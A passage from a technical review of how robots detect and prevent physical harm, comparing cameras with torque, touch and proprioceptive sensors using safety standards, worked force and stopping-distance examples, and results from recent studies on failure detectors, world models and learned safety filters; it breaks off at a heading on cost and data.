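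A reaction can reduce the force that follows the initial impact. An arm that keeps driving forward pins the hand against the table until something stops it. In 30 trials by Škerlj and Haddadin, an arm struck a rigid surface at up to 0.26 metres per second and then went limp, supporting only its own weight. The excess force was gone after 0.12 seconds on average. In the 2008 chest tests, stopping or going limp kept the force below about 75 newtons and ended it within 0.1 seconds. The chest is softer and heavier than the sled, so the force built up slowly enough for the reaction to help.

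How quickly a robot reacts to contact depends on its software as well as its sensors. Škerlj and Haddadin measured an average of 210 milliseconds to switch controllers in a widely used open-source robot framework. Their own version took about 0.01 milliseconds because it prepared all the controllers in advance. With the slower software, detecting contact in 5 milliseconds instead of 14 would hardly matter.

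The simplest ways to lower the first peak need no sensor. Halving the speed halves the force. Padding that reduced the combined stiffness to 7.5 newtons per millimetre would lower the peak to about 48 newtons. The peak would then come after 41 milliseconds, which would also give the robot time to react.

Touch cannot replace early visual warning, mainly because an early warning can prevent the impact altogether. If a camera-based monitor takes 0.2 seconds to give a warning, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 50 millimetres in that time. At the same braking rate, it then stops in about another 6 millimetres. A correct warning would therefore prevent contact with a stationary hand 6 centimetres away, even though the camera is far slower than the torque sensor.

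Some skins are also designed to detect people before contact. New Atlas' *Generative Bionics' smart robot skin prevents collisions* reports the company's claim that its humanoid, Gene.01, senses people approaching as well as touching it. The sensors that detect approach count as outside sensors even though they are built into the skin, so they are not evidence that contact sensing can predict a collision.

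### Force limits and separation in robot standards

Safety standards distinguish two kinds of protection. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits how hard it may be, while speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to slow down or stop before a person reaches it. ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the finished application. The second part incorporates the guidance on collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066.

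| | Power and force limiting | Speed and separation monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Force and pressure on each part of the body | Distance between person and robot |
| What the robot must sense | Nothing, if its design keeps forces low enough; otherwise force, torque or motor current | Where people are, and usually its own position and speed |
| Typical hardware | Light links, padding, torque sensors, skin | Laser scanners, light curtains, safety-rated cameras, joint encoders |

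The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 proposed a single limit of 150 newtons for power and force limiting. Haddadin and colleagues criticised this in 2008 as too conservative for blunt impacts, since a 50% risk of an elbow fracture corresponds to about 1,780 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 replaced the single limit with limits for each body region, based largely on pain instead of fracture. For hands and fingers, the limit is 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 newtons for a brief impact.

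The example's peak of 153 newtons is within the limit for a brief impact, but the arm would exceed the limit for sustained contact if it kept pressing at that level. A torque sensor barely changes the peak, but it can let the arm stop pressing. The specification also limits pressure, because a sharp edge can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface. Pressure depends on the contact area, which tactile skin can measure but joint torque sensors cannot.

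A robot can use this route without measuring force if its mass, speed and padding keep every foreseeable contact within the limits. Testers can confirm the contact forces with a separate measuring device.

For separation monitoring, the robot has to stay further away than the distance that both parties could cover before it stops:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowances

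The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it responds. When the system does not measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 metres per second. For the arm above, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a stopping time of 0.05 seconds, the minimum is

1.6 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.006 ≈ 0.46 m

before any allowances. The 6 centimetres that were enough for a stationary hand are far too little for one that is moving.

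This route depends mainly on outside sensors and can use cameras, so it gives some support to using vision alone. But the formula also includes the robot's speed and braking distance, which normally come from joint encoders. A designer could assume the robot's maximum speed throughout, but the required distance would be larger and the robot would stop more often. Under either route, good test results aren't enough to let an ordinary colour camera with a vision-language model take over the safety function. The sensors and software behind a safety function have to meet set requirements for reliability, including how they behave when a part fails.

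### Falls in legged robots

Unlike a collision, a fall is often predictable from internal sensors, because it depends on how far the body is leaning and how fast it is moving. A legged robot measures both, using joint encoders to track the position of its legs and an inertial unit in the torso to measure tilt and rotation.

A simple model treats the robot as a mass balanced at height z above its foot. Let x be the mass's horizontal distance ahead of the ankle and v its forward speed. With g now standing for the acceleration due to gravity, the capture point is

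ξ = x + v√(z/g)

The capture point is where the robot would need to place its support to come to rest. If this point is under the foot, the robot can recover by pressing down with its toes. If it is beyond the toes, the robot will fall unless it takes a step or holds on to something.

Suppose the mass is 0.7 metres high and 2 centimetres ahead of the ankle, and the toes are 10 centimetres ahead. At 0.2 metres per second, the capture point is 7 centimetres ahead of the ankle and the robot can recover without a step. At 0.4 metres per second, the capture point is nearly 13 centimetres ahead, beyond the toes. The mass is still well behind them, so a single image would show a robot standing almost upright. Even if the robot presses down with its toes as well as it can, the mass will pass over them about 0.26 seconds later. A monitor that computes the capture point can give a warning at the start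 of that interval, in time for a quick step or a change of posture that protects the head and hands.

Video from outside the robot could also show its lean and speed, if the frame rate were high enough and the whole body were in view. A camera on the robot's head could estimate both from how the scene moves, but less directly than an inertial unit, and not in the dark.

The calculation also assumes firm, level ground. A robot can't detect a wet patch or a missing stair from joint and tilt readings until a foot reaches it. A camera may show the missing stair several steps ahead, early enough for the robot to walk around it.

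## Do learned detectors and predictors use the extra signals?

An engineer who programs a momentum observer or a capture-point formula decides exactly how it uses the joint readings. In a learned network, training determines how much a torque or touch reading affects the output, and the effect can be close to zero. Researchers usually check this with an ablation, but they use ablations to answer different questions, and a sensor can matter for one question and hardly at all for another.

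Suppose a gripper loosens its hold on a bottle at 10 seconds and the bottle hits the floor at 12 seconds. Detection means recognising that the run is failing or has failed, for instance by seeing the broken glass. Onset localisation means working out afterwards that the trouble began at 10 seconds. Forecasting means giving a warning at 9 seconds, while the grip is still firm. Cameras have the best chance at detection, because most accidents leave something to see. In the rice-pouring experiment, touch data did little to show whether rice was currently spilling but helped predict spilling in the next second.

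### Detecting a failure

Early deep-learning work on detection added external sensors. *FINO-Net* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2020) used 229 recordings of a humanoid robot pushing, pouring, placing and stacking objects, and its network classified each action as a success or a failure. The network's F1 score, weighted across successes and failures, was 84 with colour images alone and 99 with colour, depth and sound.

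Part of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since a different colour-only network in the same study scored 90. The images also came only from before and after the robot handled the object, whereas the sound covered the whole action, so the microphone may have helped by covering a period that the images missed. A follow-up with 324 recordings, *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* (Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel, 2023), reported F1 scores of 76 with colour and 87 with all three inputs. Neither study used proprioception or contact sensing, and the second left forecasting failures to future work.

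Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues (2026) added internal readings in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction*. Six people each handed a cup to a robot 12 times. The robot placed the cup on another object, picked it up again and gave it back. The 72 recordings included 17 failures, such as dropped cups, collisions and an extra person walking into the scene. The detector, MADRI, works in four steps.

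1. A video network converts each clip of 32 frames, about two seconds, into 768 numbers.
2. The software appends readings of joint torque and gripper position.
3. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to rebuild normal clips.
4. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new clip badly, the software treats the clip as abnormal.

Adding the internal readings to vision improved detection across the range of possible alarm thresholds. In one run, when the robot reached its joint limits, the combined model showed the prolonged strain more clearly than the vision-only model. In another, the combined model avoided a false spike that the vision-only model produced. Adding a third input, a machine-generated list of relationships between the people and objects in view, made detection worse.

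The size of the improvement is uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the models only on recordings that contained a failure, and excluded one recording with missing sensor data, so a few runs could change the result. They published curves without a summary score or a margin of error. They also say combined inputs need a deeper network than vision alone, so some of the gain may come from the added depth.

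Another problem is that Ribeiro and colleagues set the alarm threshold for each recording to the value that gave the best F1 score on that recording. This requires labels showing which clips were failures, labels that aren't available while a robot is working. The comparison across all thresholds avoids this problem, but any single accuracy figure from the method would overstate its performance. The software also rescales the errors in each recording to run from 0 to 1, which it can do only once the recording is complete. The study is some evidence that joint torque helps a learned detector detect strain, but it doesn't establish how well such a detector would work live.

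### Locating when a failure began

A failure can start well before it becomes visible. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe a gripper that opened too early at 13.7 seconds, with the spill appearing at 16.4 seconds. Their benchmark, FailTime, marks the moment a failed run left every route to success and never returned to one. A missed grasp that the robot then corrects doesn't count.

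Their method, ProTracer, uses the opening of the gripper and the position and orientation of the robot's hand. It has no force readings. The software first reduces the movement to simple symbols, which record whether the gripper is opening, closing or still and whether the hand is moving. It then divides the recording into stretches in which the symbols hardly change. The cost of treating the period from *s* to *e* as one stretch is

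C(s, e) = sum over signals of the readings that differ from that signal's most common symbol

For example, a gripper might be still for four readings, closing for two and still for four more. If the recording is treated as a single stretch, two readings differ from "still". Cutting it at both changes leaves no mismatched readings within any stretch. Such cuts tend to fall where one action ends and another begins. ProTracer gives a VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the images from around the cuts and a written description of how the gripper and hand moved between them.

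The shorter recordings in FailTime last 12 seconds on average. On these, removing the sensor readings or the images had very different effects.

| Input | Onset located within 0.5 s | Average onset error | Success or failure judged correctly | Type of failure correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and sensor readings | 71% | 0.59 s | 99% | 73% |
| Images only | 31% | 1.18 s | 98% | 57% |
| Sensor readings only | 24% | 1.88 s | 90% | 15% |

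Images alone were almost enough to tell whether a run had failed. They were much less useful for telling when the failure began, and the sensor readings more than doubled the share of accurate answers on that question. The readings alone were a poor guide to what had gone wrong, as expected, since they don't show which object the robot was holding.

The timing result may somewhat overstate how much proprioception helps. The annotators looked at the same sensor signals alongside the video when they labelled the onsets, and their rules tied each onset to a robot action. A method that receives those signals therefore has an advantage in matching the labels, as the thermal camera did in the wax experiment.

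In principle, a camera with a clear view could also capture everything these readings measured, such as a gripper opening. The sensor gives the moment directly, whereas a VLM has to find it in a series of images. The plain Gemini model that Dong and colleagues used as a baseline located 28% of onsets to within half a second, but it received only one frame per second, which is coarse for that target. A higher frame rate might narrow the gap without any joint data.

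On a harder set of 100 recordings that averaged 54 seconds, plain Gemini located 9% of onsets within half a second and ProTracer located 40%. ProTracer also judged success or failure correctly in 87% of these runs, compared with 67% for plain Gemini. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 reached 88% from video alone, so a better vision model could match ProTracer's accuracy in judging success or failure. But that model located only 15% of onsets within half a second.

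ProTracer cannot warn a robot, because it needs the complete recording and then takes 40 to 60 seconds to analyse it. Its practical use is to find when past failures began, so that engineers can train a monitor on that moment instead of the moment when the damage became visible.

### Detectors that read a policy's hidden features

Some detectors take their input from inside the network that controls the robot. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the final-layer features of a VLA model, using both successful and failed runs. In simulation, its best version averaged an AUROC of 78% on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

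Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs by combining two signals. The first is the distance between the current features *f* and those in the policy's training data, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features rarely vary. The second signal is the disagreement between successive plans. A VLA model typically plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so the new plan overlaps with the unused part of the old one. A policy whose plans for the same moment keep changing is often having difficulty with the task. The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold.

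It would be easy to count these results as evidence for vision alone, because neither detector has a sensor input of its own. But both papers describe the policy's input as camera images, an instruction and the robot's own state. The features Z are therefore computed from the images V and the state readings S together, and the data-processing inequality becomes

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;V,S)

Z may contain information about danger that is missing from the images, so a good score for the detector does not show that the images were enough. It also does not show that the joint readings helped, since the policy may have learned to ignore them.

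One way to separate the two would be to retrain the policy without its joint readings and then train a new detector on its features. The new policy would probably fail in different ways, though, which would make the detectors hard to compare. Researchers could avoid this by passing the same set of recorded runs through both policies. Neither study makes this comparison in its main experiments.

The scores also combine detection with forecasting. An alarm counts as correct if the run ends in failure, even if the alarm comes after the decisive mistake. *SAFE* compares its alarms with the times people marked as the start of failure, and suggests that some alarms may come before those times. Seligmann and colleagues reward earlier alarms but do not mark when each failure began.

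Failure here mostly means an unfinished task rather than harm. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the policy's features and plans don't look unusual. For the same reason, the detector could miss a smooth, familiar-looking grasp that squeezes too hard if the policy receives no force reading.

### Forecasting contact

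A touch sensor cannot warn of a first contact by itself, but a world model can predict what the sensor will read. *FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, like the wax filter, predicts one latent state after another for a series of proposed actions. Its inputs also include touch readings and the robot's joint state, and small networks convert each predicted state into probabilities of contact and of slip.

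Before contact, the forecast depends on the images, the joint state and the planned movement. Touch still contributes through training, because the recordings include the moments when contact began. After contact, live touch readings can also distinguish states that look the same.

In *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) trained one world model on video and another on video and touch, using a sensor on each of a robot hand's four fingertips. They compared the models' predictions with real recordings. In one recording, the hand made a wiping motion just above a cloth. The vision-only model wrongly predicted that the cloth would move, while the model with touch predicted almost no movement.

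Across five tasks, adding touch reduced the error in the predicted paths of moving objects by 33% on average and reduced false movement of stationary objects by 29%. Each improvement was statistically significant on three of the five tasks. When the robot scribbled with a marker, the model with touch predicted slightly more false movement, though this difference could be due to chance.

A monitor that relied on a world model would inherit these errors, but Higuera and colleagues did not test such a monitor. They used the models to plan a real robot's movements, and report success rates up to 35% higher with touch. Each task had only five trials, so the results for individual tasks are very uncertain. Both models succeeded every time at reaching for a button, which requires little knowledge of contact.

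Ma and colleagues tested contact forecasts more directly, on a robot that grasped crisps and fruit and plugged in a USB connector. When a contact predictor was trained on visual features, its predictions of when contact began were off by an average of 1.17 frames (about 0.2 seconds). With FeelWorld's features, the average error was 0.44 frames (about 0.07 seconds). The comparison gave FeelWorld an advantage, because the vision-only version was just a small network on top of a frozen image encoder, whereas FeelWorld had also learned how these tasks unfold. The average error doesn't show how often each model predicted contact too late.

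Slip may be the more useful forecast for safety, since a robot can sometimes tighten its grip in time. Slip occurred in only 0.93% of frames. FeelWorld identified 85% of those frames, and 82% of its slip predictions were correct. These figures suggest that a model with touch can learn to predict rare slips, but they don't show how much touch contributed, because Ma and colleagues give no slip score for a vision-only model. The slip labels also came from the touch sensor's own software.

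FeelWorld predicted future images better than its vision-only baseline, but touch probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The table uses LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so lower values mean better predictions.

| | Moving freely | Around the start or end of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-only model | 0.089 | 0.127 |
| FeelWorld | 0.046 | 0.055 |
| Difference | 0.043 | 0.072 |

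FeelWorld has a gate that stops touch readings from affecting its image predictions when it expects no contact. It was still much better in free movement, where the gate should be closed, and its lead there was more than half as large as its lead around contact. That much of the lead was therefore present without live touch and may come from differences in training. The extra 0.029 around contact is a more cautious estimate of what the live readings added.

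*ChronoDreamer* (Zhou and Negrut, 2025) comes closest to a safety filter. Its world model works in simulation. It takes images, contact maps, joint angles and planned actions, and predicts future images, contact maps and joint angles. A vision-language model then judges whether the predicted future contains a collision, so the system can reject a dangerous action before the robot carries it out.

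The contact maps are images in which colour shows the strength and direction of each force, so a network designed for images can process them. Every force above a chosen maximum gets the same strength value, so the maximum has to be higher than any force limit the filter is meant to enforce. The simulator supplies exact contact forces, whereas a real robot would need sensing skin or an estimate. Zhou and Negrut describe their results as qualitative. They report plausible contact predictions and a judge that distinguishes collisions from safe movements. This shows that the design can work, but not how much the contact maps or joint angles improve it.

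### How the network combines its inputs

The simplest way to add a sensor is concatenation, which places its numbers next to the image features so that the model learns how they relate during training. MADRI does this with torque. *ContactWorld* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested concatenation with touch on 12 simulated tasks, including plugging in connectors, turning screws and searching for objects. It kept the design of the world model and planner the same and changed the inputs. A trial succeeded if the object and the robot's hand both ended within 1 centimetre and 15 degrees of the target.

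The three touch inputs were a depth map of how the sensor's soft surface deforms, a colour image of that surface and a grid of forces. The camera inputs were colour images from the wrist and from the front, and a point cloud, which is a set of coloured 3D points made with a depth camera.

| Average success | No touch | Touch as depth | Touch as colour image | Touch as forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
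| Wrist camera, colour | 20.7% | 24.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| Front camera, colour | 22.0% | 24.5% | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Point cloud | 32.1% | 30.2% | 30.7% | 36.1% |

Adding touch raised success by at most 3.6 percentage points when the cameras provided colour images. Replacing the front camera's colour images with a point cloud, without adding touch, raised it by 10 points. Better information about shape and distance therefore helped more than touch on these tasks, which supports the objection that an outside sensor can sometimes replace an internal one.

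When the model used the point cloud, two of the three forms of touch lowered its average success. Success at pulling apart a barbed connector fell from 53% to 40% when the model also received touch as a colour image. An ideal decision-maker would have ignored an unhelpful reading, but the trained model did not. Each average covers 4,800 simulated trials, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain the larger differences, though chance variation in training might.

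Better prediction did not always lead to better actions either. Adding touch to the point cloud as a colour image slowed the growth of prediction errors more than the other forms of touch input did, but it lowered success. Zhang and colleagues measured only planning, and a monitor uses a model's predictions differently, so it might still have benefited.

The best combination was the point cloud with forces. On four tasks, adding forces raised success from 32.3% to 39.5%. Most of this gain came from better predictions, since success was still 38.6% when the planner judged actions by the visual goal alone, without a touch reading to aim for. Better predictions could also help a safety monitor.

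One difficulty with concatenation is that touch readings are mostly noise while the robot moves freely. FeelWorld's gate deals with this by calculating the updated visual features as

visual features + g × (information from touch)

where *g* is 1 if the model predicts at least a 50% chance of contact, and 0 otherwise. The planner also ignores its touch goals and slip penalty until the model predicts contact. Ma and colleagues compared this with a planner that used touch throughout and with one that used only vision, in 40 real trials per task.

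| Successful trials out of 40 | Crisps | Fruit | USB connector | Total out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 16 | 28 | 15 | 59 |
| Touch used throughout | 19 | 30 | 20 | 69 |
| Touch used after predicted contact | 33 | 35 | 30 | 98 |

Using touch throughout added 10 successes, which could be due to chance. Using the same sensor only after predicted contact added another 29. A researcher who tested only the simpler design might have concluded that touch barely helps.

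The gate's dependence on the model's own forecast is a weakness for safety work. If the model fails to predict a contact, the gate stays closed at that point in the forecast, and the predicted images continue as if no contact had occurred. The robot can correct this only when it takes new readings and plans again. A monitor most needs to catch unexpected contacts, and these trials did not test them separately.

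Internal signals can also have little effect on training because visual inputs far outnumber them. If a seven-jointed arm adds seven torque values to a list with 768 visual numbers, the torques make up less than 1% of the list. A network trained to reduce its average error over the whole list lowers that error only slightly by getting the torques right, unless its designers scale them up or give them their own training target. FeelWorld has separate targets for contact, surface deformation and slip. ForceVLA improved far more with a dedicated force module than with the force reading appended to its other inputs.

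The format of sensor readings affects a model's accuracy even without retraining. On FailTime's shorter recordings, Gemini located 28% of onsets to within half a second using video alone. Adding a table of raw sensor values raised this to 48%, while ProTracer's selected images and written descriptions raised it to 71% with the same VLM. An ablation therefore measures a sensor together with a particular way of using it, and a small gain may mean that the network made poor use of a valuable reading. Replacing the live readings with random noise tests more directly whether the network relies on them. If its output hardly changes, it was not relying on them.

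## The case for cameras alone

Someone can accept that torque and touch readings carry extra information and still prefer a monitor that uses only cameras. The strongest case for this combines three arguments. Images are often enough to determine the state the monitor needs. A model can learn to infer much of what images don't show directly. And a network given both body readings and images sometimes performs worse than one given images alone.

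Images contain the information needed to predict many hazards. A robot that drives around a building mostly has to avoid walls, furniture and people. A forward-facing camera shows the ones in the robot's path, and a few recent frames show how fast they are approaching. The difficulty is training a network to extract this information reliably enough to control the brakes.

### Learning from a filter that knows the true state

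A simulator tracks the exact position and velocity of everything in a scene. Engineers can write a safety filter (the teacher) that uses these values, run it in simulation, and train another filter (the student) to give the same answers from camera images. Only the student runs on the real robot. The wax filter that had a thermal camera only during training used extra information in a similar way.

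Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, applied this method to a wheeled robot that shares its space with a moving person. Their teacher uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot's state is safe and zero at the boundary. It allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. As a simplified example, let h be the distance left before the robot gets too close to a wall, and let α be 1 per second. With 0.5 metres left, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second, but with 0.1 metres left it may approach at only 0.1. The function in the study also depends on the relative velocity of robot and obstacle. When the navigation policy's command u_nom would break the rule, the teacher replaces it with the nearest command that obeys it:

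u_safe = the allowed command u with the smallest ‖u − u_nom‖²

The student receives three recent camera frames, the robot's forward speed from a wheel encoder, and the policy's command. Training reduces the average squared difference between the student's output and u_safe.

This works only where the student can infer from its inputs what the teacher is reacting to. With squared error, the best student outputs the average of the teacher's answers over all situations that produce the same inputs. Suppose a person behind a pillar is equally likely to step out on the left or the right, and the teacher always steers the other way. The student would average the two answers and drive straight ahead. A teacher that knew which opaque bottles were full would cause the same problem in the pouring task.

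Yoo and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting the teacher. It considers the person only if they appear in at least one of the student's three frames. It estimates the person's present position from the last sighting and adds a safety margin because the person may have changed speed or direction since. Without the margin, the student collided with people on 15.3% of journeys, compared with 10.8% with it.

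The study used photorealistic copies of three real places and trained one student for each. The table gives averages over three navigation policies, with 900 simulated journeys per filter.

| Filter | No collision | Hit a person | Hit a fixed obstacle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 48.9% |
| Student | 86.1% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 74.0% |
| Teacher | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 76.8% |

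The student achieved 86% of the teacher's reduction in collisions. It also did better than SAFER-Splat, an existing filter that received the person's true position but did not account for their velocity, and averaged 73% of journeys without a collision.

The results carried over to a real robot. Yoo and colleagues ran 90 journeys without a filter and 90 with the student, among five people who had not appeared in the training data. Journeys without a collision rose from 39 to 71, and successful journeys from 37 to 62. The student took 9.2 milliseconds per decision on the robot's own computer, far less than the vision-language monitors.

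This is good evidence that a filter can avoid most collisions without depth sensors, maps or touch. But the robot is not yet safe, since 10 of the 90 filtered journeys ended in a collision with a person. Each student also learned only one place, and Yoo and colleagues leave unfamiliar places to future work. The comparison doesn't include a teacher that always knows where the person is and how they are moving, so it doesn't show how many collisions came from information missing from the three frames.

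The student isn't strictly vision-only either, because it also receives wheel speed, which is proprioception. The frames probably show roughly how fast the robot is moving, but Yoo and colleagues did not test a student without the wheel encoder. A designer has little reason to leave the encoder out, since it is cheap and directly measures speed, which the network would otherwise have to estimate.

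### Estimating force from images

Force seems a harder quantity for a camera, but a camera can measure it when something soft bends. For a simple spring,

F = kx

where x is the deformation and k is the stiffness. The camera measures x, and k has to come from somewhere else. If the robot's own finger bends, engineers can measure its stiffness in advance and use the same value for every object. If the object bends, a new object may be twice as stiff as the ones in the training data, and the same visible deformation then means twice the force.

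In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate force from wrist-camera images of a gripper's soft, ribbed fingers, which bend around whatever they hold. They recorded the gripper pressing against 19 printed shapes mounted on a force sensor and trained the network on 47.5 minutes of these recordings. On three new recordings, the network's average error was 0.91 newtons, compared with 4.20 newtons for an estimate from the gripper's motor current.

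Here the camera beat an internal sensor, although the internal method was basic. It assumed that force rises linearly with current, and a better friction model might have narrowed the gap. The camera method also estimates only how hard the fingers press, so it misses the sideways drag that precedes a slip.

Chen and colleagues then used the estimates to label demonstrations and trained a policy to propose movements along with the force each would produce. Choosing the proposal closest to a target force raised success at picking berries from 0 to 11 of 15 trials. The robot doesn't compare the proposed force with a live estimate during the task, so the system doesn't detect when the grip becomes too tight for an unexpected reason.

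The best figures for an object outside the training data come from *A Model-based Visual Contact Localization and Force Sensing System* (Zuo, Yang and Chua, 2026). The system simulates the soft finger and calculates which force would bend it into the shape the camera records. The camera also measures depth, so this is not a pure RGB result. In tests on three objects, including an irregular one that was new to the system, the force error averaged 0.48 newtons over the whole grasp and stayed below 0.8 newtons in all but the hardest condition. A network trained on video without the physical model was also accurate on the two familiar objects but much less so on the new one.

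An error of half a newton is negligible beside the 140-newton limit for pressing on a person's hand, but it matters more for fragile objects. In the same study, the gripper lifted a crisp at an estimated 5 newtons and broke it at 5.43. The estimate also lagged the start of contact by about 0.25 seconds, which is too slow for an impact but may be fast enough for a slowly tightening grip.

The problem is harder for surgical robots because the tissue bends rather than the instrument. In *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated the force on a pig's colon using images from a two-lens endoscope. With the tissue in new positions and the camera at new angles, the error was 1.30 newtons, compared with 2.74 for a network that received ordinary images from one lens. Much of the improvement came from describing the tissue's shape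 relative to its own axis instead of the camera's. Without that step, the error was 3.00 newtons.

These tests varied the viewpoint but used similar tissue, since both samples came from one section of colon. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different stiffness or thickness would change how deformation relates to force. Their system also processes only about one frame per second, mostly because estimating depth is slow.

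When nothing visibly bends, a model can only infer the force from other clues. *EgoPHI* reports an average force error about 2 newtons lower than earlier methods for human hands, and its method also works on objects that were not in its training data. But *Ego2X* (2026), which transfers human video to robots, states that images from one colour camera cannot uniquely determine internal grasp forces. It instead estimates how the load is shared between parts of the hand.

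*Learning to Predict Contact Force Distributions from Vision Leveraging Object Geometry Priors* (Hanai, Domae and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the forces inside a pile of household goods from a single image. Hanai and colleagues tested it on 50 objects held back from training. Such a model can learn that a metal block is usually heavier than a sponge, which helps a robot choose how to pull something out of the pile. They aim only for rough predictions and warn that containers with hidden contents can mislead the model, which is a serious weakness in a safety monitor.

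### How body readings can make a policy worse

The most surprising evidence for vision alone is that some policies improved when they lost a sensor. In one experiment in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, a robot learned to put a pen in a holder from demonstrations on a table 80 centimetres high. The results table shows successes out of 30 trials at that height and two others.

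| Input to the policy | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and body state | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Images and body state, with the height reading corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Images only, standard wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

When the table is always 80 centimetres high, the gripper's height is nearly enough to determine when the fingers should close. A network can learn this rule and ignore the image of the pen. On a lower table, the rule would close the fingers in mid-air. The height sensor was accurate throughout, but adjusting its reading by the difference in table height restored perfect success, which is strong evidence that the policy had learned such a shortcut.

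Removing the body state helped only if the policy gave its commands as movements relative to the gripper's current position, such as 2 centimetres down, and the cameras showed everything relevant to the task. When the policy gave absolute positions or joint angles instead, it failed every test at new heights and positions, even without the body state.

Adding a camera could hurt performance in a similar way. When the pen holder stood 20 centimetres from its usual place, the image-only policy succeeded in 80% of trials without an overhead camera and in none with one. Any input that is predictable in training but different in use, not just proprioception, can therefore cause a network to make errors.

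Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain how training can produce this neglect of the images. In simplified form, suppose a network predicts an action by adding a contribution s from the body readings to a contribution v from the images. If a is the demonstrated action, the squared error is (a − s − v)², and the signal that trains the vision part is its slope:

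−2(a − s − v)

Body readings are few and clean, so the network quickly learns to use them. As the remaining error shrinks, so does the training signal for the vision part. If the demonstrated movement is 10 millimetres and the body readings already predict 9, the vision part receives a tenth of the signal it would receive alone. This does no harm in the demonstrations, but when an object is somewhere new, the body readings give the wrong answer and the vision part has not learned enough to correct it.

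Lu and colleagues tested the effect of adding internal sensing in a simulated assembly task. An image-only policy controlled the robot, except for ten time steps in which a policy using both images and internal sensing took over. The switch made little difference during steady movement, but it noticeably lowered success when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together, which is when it most needs vision.

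Their remedy keeps both inputs and changes the training. Software divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement, and a small network estimates the probability ρ that a moment falls in a transition between them. Training then multiplies each update to the proprioceptive part by λ(1 − ρ), where λ is a constant. The proprioceptive part therefore learns less at transitions, which leaves more error for the vision part to learn from.

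| Policy | Simulation, average of 8 tasks | Real robots, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 73% | 76 of 120 |
| Images and body state, ordinary training | 63% | 52 of 120 |
| Images and body state, adjusted training | 81% | 99 of 120 |

The extra input lowered performance under ordinary training but improved it when the training was adjusted. The same pattern appeared in Octo, an existing VLA model, which succeeded on average 83% of the time with images alone, 73% with both inputs, and 90% with both inputs after the adjustment. The advantage also held when objects started outside the range of positions in the demonstrations.

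The harm is real, but it is a reason to try training the network differently before giving up the sensor. The readings in both studies were positions and the gripper's opening, which are often visible to a camera. Neither study tested joint torque or touch.

### From policies to monitors

A shortcut that ruins a policy won't necessarily affect a separate monitor. The pen policy learned to connect the gripper's height with the next movement because the demonstrations consistently paired them. A monitor learns from examples of danger, which may follow a different pattern. If the policy closes the fingers in mid-air, a monitor with both camera images and internal sensor readings could detect that the gripper's height doesn't match the scene.

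Monitors can also learn shortcuts. If every collision in the training data happened beside the same shelf, a monitor that uses joint angles could learn to warn whenever the arm was beside that shelf, and miss collisions elsewhere. A camera-only monitor could make the same mistake by learning to warn whenever the shelf is in view.

Yoo and colleagues identified a related risk in their safety filter. Because most commands need no correction, a student network can achieve a low average error by copying the policy's command and ignoring the images. They also trained the network to predict from the images alone whether a person was in view. None of their ablations removed this task, so it is unclear how much it helped.

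Engineers can also use a sensor without feeding its readings into the vision network. A robot could stop if either a camera monitor or a torque threshold raised an alarm. The torque readings could not then weaken the vision network's training, but the robot would stop for false alarms from either one.

A safety filter can also use joint angles in a geometric calculation, without being trained to interpret them. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses them to calculate the positions of points all over the arm, then compares these with a map of obstacles made from depth images. In simulated tasks, the filter raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%. This gain comes from the whole filter, including the depth images, so it doesn't show how much the joint angles contributed.

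Direct evidence on monitors is scarce. Ribeiro and colleagues found that joint torque improved their failure detector, but they trained and tested it on the same handover task. The pen experiment suggests a better test, which would train monitors with and without body readings at one table height and then test them on dangers at another. Until someone runs such tests, results from policies are only a reason to check a monitor for shortcuts.

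### Cost, data and transfer

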